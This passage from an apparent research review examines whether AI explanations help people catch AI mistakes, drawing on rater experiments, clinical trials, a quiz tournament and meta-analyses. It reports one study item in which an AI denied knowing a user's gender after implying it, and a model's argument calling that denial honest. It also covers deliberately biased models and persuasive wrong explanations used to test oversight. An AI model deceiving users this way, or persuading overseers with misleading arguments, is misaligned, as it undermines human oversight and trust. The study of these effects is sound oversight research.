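Assisted people made more of the AI's mistakes and fewer of their own. Overall accuracy moved by only about one or two points, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the change. The fall in oracle accuracy matters if a developer hopes to choose between the human and AI answers afterwards, because people are now right less often when the AI is wrong.

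The subtask committees technically achieved complementarity, at 64.5% against 63.4% for Gemini, and the difference on the test items was larger than chance would explain. But this advantage seems to depend on three people voting. The average individual with subtasks was right on about 64% of the test items (calculated here in the same way), slightly below Gemini's 64.9%.

The effects also varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 points, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions, where the assistant had no access to web search.

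### How the wrong arguments persuaded people

In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The AI replied that the user was statistically less likely to have one, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised this denial as deceptive. In its first candidate, Sonnet judged the message honest, saying the AI had truthfully reported its lack of information. In its second, Sonnet noted that the earlier reply implied the user was male. Two of the three assisted raters still chose the first.

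When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another listed candidate was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on the task about preferred replies. Raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply following it. The wrong candidates may have come with better arguments, or raters may have found them plausible for the same reasons the model ranked them highly.

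The subtasks could persuade people more subtly. In one item, raters had to decide which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's sub-answers favoured the second reply for its empathy and detail. Gemini also wrote that both replies shared the same middle and closing paragraphs, but its overall recommendation of the second reply didn't take this into account. The sub-answers were laid out as if they weighed the question, but they repeatedly restated Gemini's preference. All three assisted raters chose the second reply, while all three unaided raters chose the first, as the user had.

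The method also left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People mostly reviewed the AI's work instead of contributing the parts it lacked.

### What the comparison can establish

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted people do not identify causal effects. They collected the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and they cannot establish from their records that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot task, the unaided group had only 11 people, compared with 21 in the candidate-answer group and 43 in the subtask group. If those 11 people were unusually careful, that would explain some of the apparent harm from assistance on that task.

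The researchers classified each item by whether the AI answered it correctly when working alone, not by whether the advice a rater saw was correct. The two could differ, especially on the factual and cultural questions, where the AI working alone could search the web and the assistants could not. The drops from 36.7% to 20.6% and from 36.2% to 21.8% are therefore not exact measures of how often people followed wrong advice.

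Two mistakes in the data nearly produced the wrong conclusions. On the factual questions, ratings left over from an earlier collection gave the unaided committees about seven members instead of three, which made them more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On the cultural questions, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the subtask group's ratings. Correcting this removed most of the subtask method's apparent advantage.

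The main pattern is still credible because it also appeared in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Khanna and colleagues, and it appeared when Jain and colleagues showed raters the full output.

### Choosing between the answers automatically

If people are poor at deciding when to override the AI, software might decide for them. Shi and colleagues collected the human and AI answers separately and used rules to choose between them. One rule picked the more confident source. Another used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict how likely each source was to be right.

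They tried these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pair. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

This standard is hard to meet because the better source differs between datasets, and a developer may not know in advance which it is. Following the more confident source raised accuracy on all the test items to 67.9%, from 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The oracle would have reached 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

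The rules failed because confidence did not reliably identify errors. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's did so 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that people had answered correctly. A rule that treated this agreement as confidence kept all 39 mistakes.

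Jain and colleagues had more success because their fact-checker's confidence identified a group of sentences on which people were clearly better than the AI. Shi and colleagues had no equally dependable signal in their tasks.

### A quiz tournament

Human-AI teams did much better in a competition between experienced quiz players. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments in which 23 players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team decided beforehand whether to let its AI answer or mute it. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave the team's final answer.

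On the second kind of question, the players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer was right 59.4% of the time. The final answer was right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 81.2% of cases in which the players or either AI were right at first. This was possible because the players sometimes used the suggestions to find an answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed. The players kept 98.0% of their right answers, and when they were wrong and an AI was right, they adopted the AI's answer 94.4% of the time.

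Explanations seem to have had little influence on teams' decisions to revise their answers. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams made these decisions. Teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of them, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in only 4.4%. Confidence scores were the reason in 2.2%, and following them led to the right answer just over half the time.

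Agreement could also mislead a team. When one AI repeated the players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. This resembles the double-counting problem described earlier.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features typical of explanations for right answers with the features that attracted players. A language model rated whether each explanation showed understanding of the question, and these ratings were 76% accurate at identifying right answers. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or used wording close to the question's. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, since an AI might give better explanations on easier questions.

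Players had more difficulty when they had to decide before seeing an answer. The researchers estimated that muting the AI earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving it active would have. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, after the AI could already have lost the team points.

The quiz had several features that the safety judgments lacked. The players were experienced and motivated, they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the question writers targeted the weaknesses of both people and AI. Quiz answers may also be easier to check than most judgments. A player who can't recall a name may recognise it on sight, but someone reading an argument that a message is honest can't recognise the right answer in the same way.

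## Clinicians and caseworkers: professional trials and systems in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no special knowledge of the task. Experts may benefit more from an explanation because they can recognise a bad reason. Trials with clinicians test this on cases where the researchers know the right answer. Studies of systems in daily use show how people respond to advice when the consequences are real, but they rarely show what an explanation contributed.

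### Deliberately biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each saw two patients without AI advice and six with it. The advice came from an ordinary model for three of the six and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.

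About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table adds the published changes to the unaided accuracy:

| Advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

When the AI's advice was biased, the heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

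The explanations did look different when the model was biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-based model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The second premise of the argument for explanations held here but the third failed, even though every participant knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They can't tell from a coloured patch over a collarbone that the model is using the patient's age.

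Heatmaps have also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's gain was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, practice could explain that small gain.

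### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for the characteristics dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. It then names the characteristics and outlines where it found them, whereas a heatmap would show only where. A doctor can look at an outlined area and decide whether the characteristic is really there. If the system found exactly two and she rejects one, she knows that it would not have diagnosed melanoma without that one, so the system passes Weld and Bansal's "what if" test.

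In a study with 116 clinicians, these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that the explanations also raised 51 dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless cases) from 77.8% with predictions alone to 81.0%. The gain did not vary with the dermatologists' experience.

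This is among the best evidence that an explanation can help experts, because the study compared it with the AI's prediction alone, not with unaided work. But the same dermatologists took part in both phases, so practice may have contributed. The average also doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong advice or followed the AI more often.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct AI advice, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

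### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The article reports that lay people trusted prose explanations whether they were right or wrong, whereas wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, who did best with only the AI's prediction. The details in the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), support the claim about lay people much better than the claims about physicians.

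In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin growths were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. All participants saw its prediction and confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

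| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prose explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and prose explanations had the largest effect. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma. Its explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a standard warning sign and was plausible from the photograph.

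Prose explanations still led to the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the table held for a less accurate AI, prose would beat the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (calculated here). But the differences in accuracy between the explanations were not statistically significant, and even the group with prose reached only about 77%, compared with the AI's 83%.

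In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. Advice raised that by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and the confidence score, and by 17.7 points when they also read a prose explanation. The report that physicians did best without explanations is based on this difference, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 20.7 points worse with prose to 4.4 points better).

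Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes their expertise as a firewall. However, the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before seeing the advice, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician would have been right on about 0.3 of those before seeing the advice, so the experiment could hardly have detected much harm.

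To check the role of expertise, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task and found that a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI would also fit this definition if her own diagnosis was wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Students know less than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential even if they followed the AI no more often.

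The physicians' more obvious problem was that they made little use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, yet physicians using it got their first diagnosis right only about 33% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first. Prose explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08).

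Both experiments also varied when people saw the advice. Some made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the advice immediately and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same either way, for both lay people and physicians. But seeing the advice first increased the share of people Xu and colleagues call deferential, by 19 percentage points among physicians who read prose explanations. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The similar final accuracy suggests the same trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance as in the experiments on cognitive forcing.

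### Answers with sources

A language model can also support its answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, which a physician could use to check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology, most with at least four years' experience after their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, some of which the AI got wrong. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

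Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The adoption rate t was 64.3% and the correction rate s was 64.6%, but both depended strongly on how the physicians had rated the passages:

| | Judged that a passage supported the AI's answer | Judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

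Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can make a wrong answer look well-founded. The cited passage may cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. In Fok and Weld's example, by contrast, the source states Einstein's birthplace, which answers the question directly.

The same counts show that the physicians' ratings were somewhat useful for telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. When they and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, physicians found a supporting passage for 71% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. They then largely acted on their ratings. Some physicians may also have judged the sources more generously because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. They rated the passages after seeing the answer, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages at random. No group saw the AI's answers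 without sources, so the study can't show whether the sources made decisions better or worse.

Physicians lost more right answers through under-reliance than through the false reliance highlighted in the paper's title. They gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong, but failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times. By these counts, the AI alone was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the team did not achieve complementarity. The AI was much more accurate than the physicians, as in several of the clinical studies in the theory section where doctors also rejected too much good advice.

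Frequent wrong advice can still do serious harm. Chanda and colleagues cite a trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI. The kind of explanation may also matter. LMU's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), which reports on a radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), states that language models can improve diagnostic accuracy but that how they explain their recommendations is crucial. A poor result with cited passages therefore might not apply to other formats.

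### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Clinicians may also misuse advice because they don't know how much of it is new to them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with contextual information the AI did not have, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

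Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, which is the correlation neglect described in the theory section.

An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. Suppose the AI's evidence for a disease would justify multiplying the odds by four if all of it were new to the radiologist, but she underweights it and multiplies by two. If she had already seen half of that evidence, two is the right factor and her mistakes cancel out. She should have multiplied by four if she had seen none of it, and left her estimate unchanged if she had seen all of it.

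An explanation that listed the AI's findings might help her tell these situations apart, even if it revealed no mistake. The experiment didn't test this, because the radiologists received predictions without reasons. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

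### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For some time a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have given.

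Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had no explanation of individual scores and were unaware of the fault. However, they knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's history themselves.

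This is encouraging evidence that professionals can resist wrong advice without understanding how a system produced it, but they may not have detected the fault. A worker who reads that a family has a long history with the agency will tend to judge the risk as high, and the tool would also have scored it high if it had calculated its inputs correctly. She can disagree with a faulty score without suspecting a fault. "Wrong" here means different from the intended score, which may itself have been a poor guide to what happened to the child.

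Jabbour's clinicians also had information besides the AI's advice, including laboratory results and the patient's history, but still followed biased advice. One possible reason the caseworkers differed is that they used the same tool every day. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed workers at the same agency and found that they received little information about how the tool worked but formed their own ideas about it from experience. The workers relied on knowledge about families that the tool could not capture, but also felt pressure from the organisation to follow the scores.

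### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. One department used AI tools for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating a child's age from the bones. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgment without giving a reason, which made the radiologists less certain.

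Only the lung department regularly used the AI's results in its final judgments. When its radiologists disagreed with the AI, they took the time to go back to the images and tried to relate what the AI had marked to what they could see, in effect working out their own explanation of its result. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and generally left the AI's results out of their decisions.

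Formally, all three departments had a human-AI team, but in two of them the AI contributed little. The study examined how people worked and did not measure their accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the lung radiologists made more accurate diagnoses. The departments also weren't a controlled comparison, because a radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a lung scan, but with an estimated bone age she has no particular place to look.

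### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

A system can also comment only after the person has decided. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced such an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read what the clinician entered in the patient's record and responded with a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow and red signals came with a written comment on the possible problem, and clinicians had to look at red comments before continuing. The assistant had only the record, while clinicians could also see and question the patient, and they made the final decision.

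Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI and Penda carried out the study together, so both had an interest in a good result. The assistant may also have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make their care look better to reviewers.

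The result shows augmentation in real clinics, but the AI was looking for the clinicians' mistakes, whereas explanations are supposed to help people find the AI's. This fits Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's finding that one partner can safely help by catching the other's obvious errors. We don't know how much the written comments contributed, because no group received only the red light, which might have been enough to make a clinician think again. Penda also coached its clinicians and encouraged them to use the tool, which may explain part of the improvement.

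### What users ask for

Interviews show what people want from an explanation, which is not always what improves their decisions. For *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Sunnie Kim, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, and showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation, including heatmaps and examples of similar images. Most wanted practical information more than technical detail. They hoped to learn when to trust the app, how to take photographs it could identify more easily, and how to recognise birds themselves. They preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, much as a birdwatcher would.

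The experiments support some of these wishes. Information about when to trust an AI helped people in several of the studies on teaching its weaknesses, and the melanoma system that named familiar characteristics improved dermatologists' accuracy. But the interviews did not test whether any of the mock-ups helped people identify birds. In the review of medical imaging, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but the experiments with hospital clinicians and neurosurgeons found no clear benefit from them.

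In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 study, 17 of 22 interviewees were concerned that an AI might be confidently wrong. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be detected from an examination the doctor didn't do or from uncertainty in the doctor's voice. If an AI gives a wrong answer with confidence, he added, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it." Even when an AI makes the same mistake as a colleague, the mistake may lack the signs that people have learned to watch for.

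### The legal requirement

Regulators also have some hope that people can catch an AI's errors. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can correctly interpret the output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

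The article doesn't prescribe any particular kind of explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could override any biased advice they saw, and half of them had a heatmap to help them interpret it. A developer could provide both an override and an explanation and still have users who fail to notice when the system is wrong. To find out whether users notice, someone would have to give them wrong advice in a test and count how often they reject it.

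### Why field records rarely isolate the effect of an explanation

Hospital and agency records usually contain the AI's advice and the final decision, but not what the person would have decided alone, so nobody can calculate s and t from them. Everyone who uses a system also tends to see the same display, so there is no comparison group that had the advice without the explanation. Comparing results from before and after a system was introduced mixes its effects with those of the training, reminders and new procedures that came with it.

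The right answer is often unknown as well. If a child-welfare worker decides against an investigation, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger. Patients who recover don't always come back for the test that would have confirmed their diagnosis.

A realistic effect would be hard to detect even in a randomised trial in a working clinic. Suppose the person is right and the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and an explanation raises the share of those cases in which she corrects the AI by ten percentage points. The team's accuracy then rises by half a percentage point. If accuracy is around 85%, a trial would need about 80,000 cases with the explanation and 80,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated here, treating the cases as independent). The Kenyan study had about 40,000 visits, and physicians reviewed only a seventh of them.

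Laboratory trials avoid this problem by making bad advice common. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial received biased advice for half of the patients they assessed with AI, which made the effect of that advice easy to measure but may have changed how they used the AI. A hospital could instead record clinicians' first diagnoses, hide the explanation in a random selection of cases, and compare cases with and without the explanation only where the clinician and the AI had disagreed. The hospital would need far fewer confirmed diagnoses, and it could calculate s and t separately for the two sets of cases.

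## Meta-analyses: what the experiments show when pooled

Combining many experiments may reveal an effect too small to detect in one. A meta-analysis converts the experiments' results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The published averages for human-AI teams range from clearly positive to clearly negative, mostly because researchers compared the teams with different baselines.

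### Hedges' g

The usual scale is Hedges' g. When researchers want to know about complementarity, they calculate

g = J × (team's mean − better partner's mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants' scores vary, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. The better partner is the person or the AI, whichever scores higher on average alone. To measure augmentation, researchers use the mean of unassisted people instead of the better partner's mean.

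If a team averages 78%, the AI alone averages 80%, and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, then g is about −0.25. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Because g has no units, researchers can pool studies that measure accuracy on X-rays with studies that measure errors in estimating apartment prices. But g depends on the length of the test. If everyone's true accuracy is 80%, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a test of 20 cases, but only 4 on a test of 100. A gain of two percentage points is then g = 0.22 on the short test and g = 0.50 on the long one (calculated here), so a pooled g doesn't translate reliably into percentage points.

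### Teams against their better member

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the team. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment may test several displays or use several measures. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

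| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks that involve deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks that involve creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

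On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the teams did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that this was the group's most surprising finding, because many people would have expected the teams to do quite a bit better.

Comparing the team with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the AI, makes the result look slightly worse than it is. When the two are equally good, chance determines which scores higher in the experiment, and the higher score is partly luck. With 50 people working alone and an AI whose accuracy is known exactly, this bias is at most about 0.06 (calculated here), so it can't account for an average of −0.23.

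The average of 0.64 for teams compared with unassisted people is probably too high because of publication bias. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which the team beat unassisted people, and they did not correct for this. They found no such signs for studies comparing the team with its better member.

The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a text or making an image combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the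 true effect could easily be negative. Jain and colleagues' later success with dividing sentences between an AI and human raters is stronger evidence for dividing the work than this average is.

### Why it matters which partner is stronger

The largest contrast in the table is between teams in which the person was the stronger partner and teams in which the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust an AI. They cite Cabrera and colleagues' experiment on behaviour descriptions, in which the AI was 73% accurate on both birds and hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds and 55% on the reviews, and the team beat both partners only on the birds.

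The arithmetic from the theory section suggests another explanation, in which people are equally good at judging the AI in both situations. Suppose exactly one partner is right in 30% of cases, and the person always has a correction rate s of 0.8 and an adoption rate t of 0.5.

- If the person is the one who is right in 20% of cases and the AI in 10%, she gains 5 points by adopting the AI's right answers and loses 4 by giving up her own. The team finishes one point above her.
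- If the AI is the one who is right in 20% and the person in 10%, she corrects the AI in 8% of cases and rejects its right answers in 10%. The team finishes two points below the AI.

The reversal arises because this person favours her own answers. If the two rates were swapped, so that she favoured the AI's, the team would beat a stronger AI but do worse than a stronger person. We would therefore expect the pooled pattern if people typically accept too little advice, as the doctors did in most of the seven clinical studies. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled overall performance but not s and t, so we cannot use their data to distinguish this explanation from theirs.

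### What explanations add to the advice

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well teams did, and they suggest that researchers give these topics less attention. But their analysis largely compares different experiments, and an experiment that includes explanations may differ from one that doesn't in many other ways. A better test compares people who received advice with explanations to people in the same experiment who received the advice alone.

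*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine papers on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without AI (g = 0.59). Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's prediction was just 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

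That second comparison had only 999 observations, and it didn't isolate explanations as this report defines them, because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. They therefore classified the group in Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as having received an explanation. No group in that experiment saw the answer alone, so the comparison excluded it.

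Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the exercise with 27 papers. The averages from the three meta-analyses fit together once they are sorted by comparison:

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice against no AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
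| Any team against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Any team against better partner | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People make better decisions with explained AI advice than without any, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the advice rather than the explanation. Explained advice can also help people even when the AI alone would have done better. Advocates and critics of explanations can both quote these papers accurately if they leave out what explained advice was compared with.

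Haag's estimate of 0.09 comes from 7,706 participants and is barely statistically significant. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, it corresponds to about one percentage point. Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the experiment began. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

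Haag's data give only limited support to the idea that this small average conceals large benefits in some settings and large harms in others. Removing five unusual results eliminated most of the between-study variation that exceeded chance, and the average stayed at about 0.10. The kind of explanation didn't account for the variation. The average effect was 0.11 for highlighting or weighting features, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the AI's answer, but these differences could be due to chance.

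However, Haag included only experiments in which different people worked with and without explanations, because people who do both may improve through practice. That rule excludes designs like the 2024 melanoma study, in which the same dermatologists became more accurate when the AI named characteristics they already used. So a small average effect across the included experiments doesn't rule out that well-designed explanations could help experts.

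A positive average also doesn't show that explanations helped anyone recognise the AI's mistakes. Explanations could produce an effect of about the size Haag found just by making people more likely to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are.

### The dispute over feedback

Julian Berger and colleagues think the averages are too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (PNAS, September 2026), they reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants found out the right answers as they worked. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice.

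They then estimated how teams compared with their better member, depending on whether participants had feedback and explanations. The figures for conditions without explanations come from the supplement to the preprint, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
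| Feedback | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among conditions with explanations, teams did better by 0.60 with feedback than without it, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The Bayes factor was 21, so the data were about 21 times as likely under models with an effect of feedback as under models without one. Among conditions without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

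Berger and colleagues concluded in their preprint that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn from feedback. In the published paper, they reported the same numbers but weakened "only" to "mainly" and added that their results are correlational.

They had good reason to be cautious, because none of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment. The studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, gave everyone feedback but also chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects never changed. This is reassuring, but adjusting for one feature at a time doesn't account for features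 that occur together. Knowing which partner was stronger also doesn't show how close the two were in accuracy.

The estimate of 0.30 is uncertain. It rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The supplement lists five papers that combined feedback with explanations. Readers can't use its table to work out how much each paper contributed to the 24, because the table attributes 137 effect sizes to the studies with feedback, while the analysis used 98.

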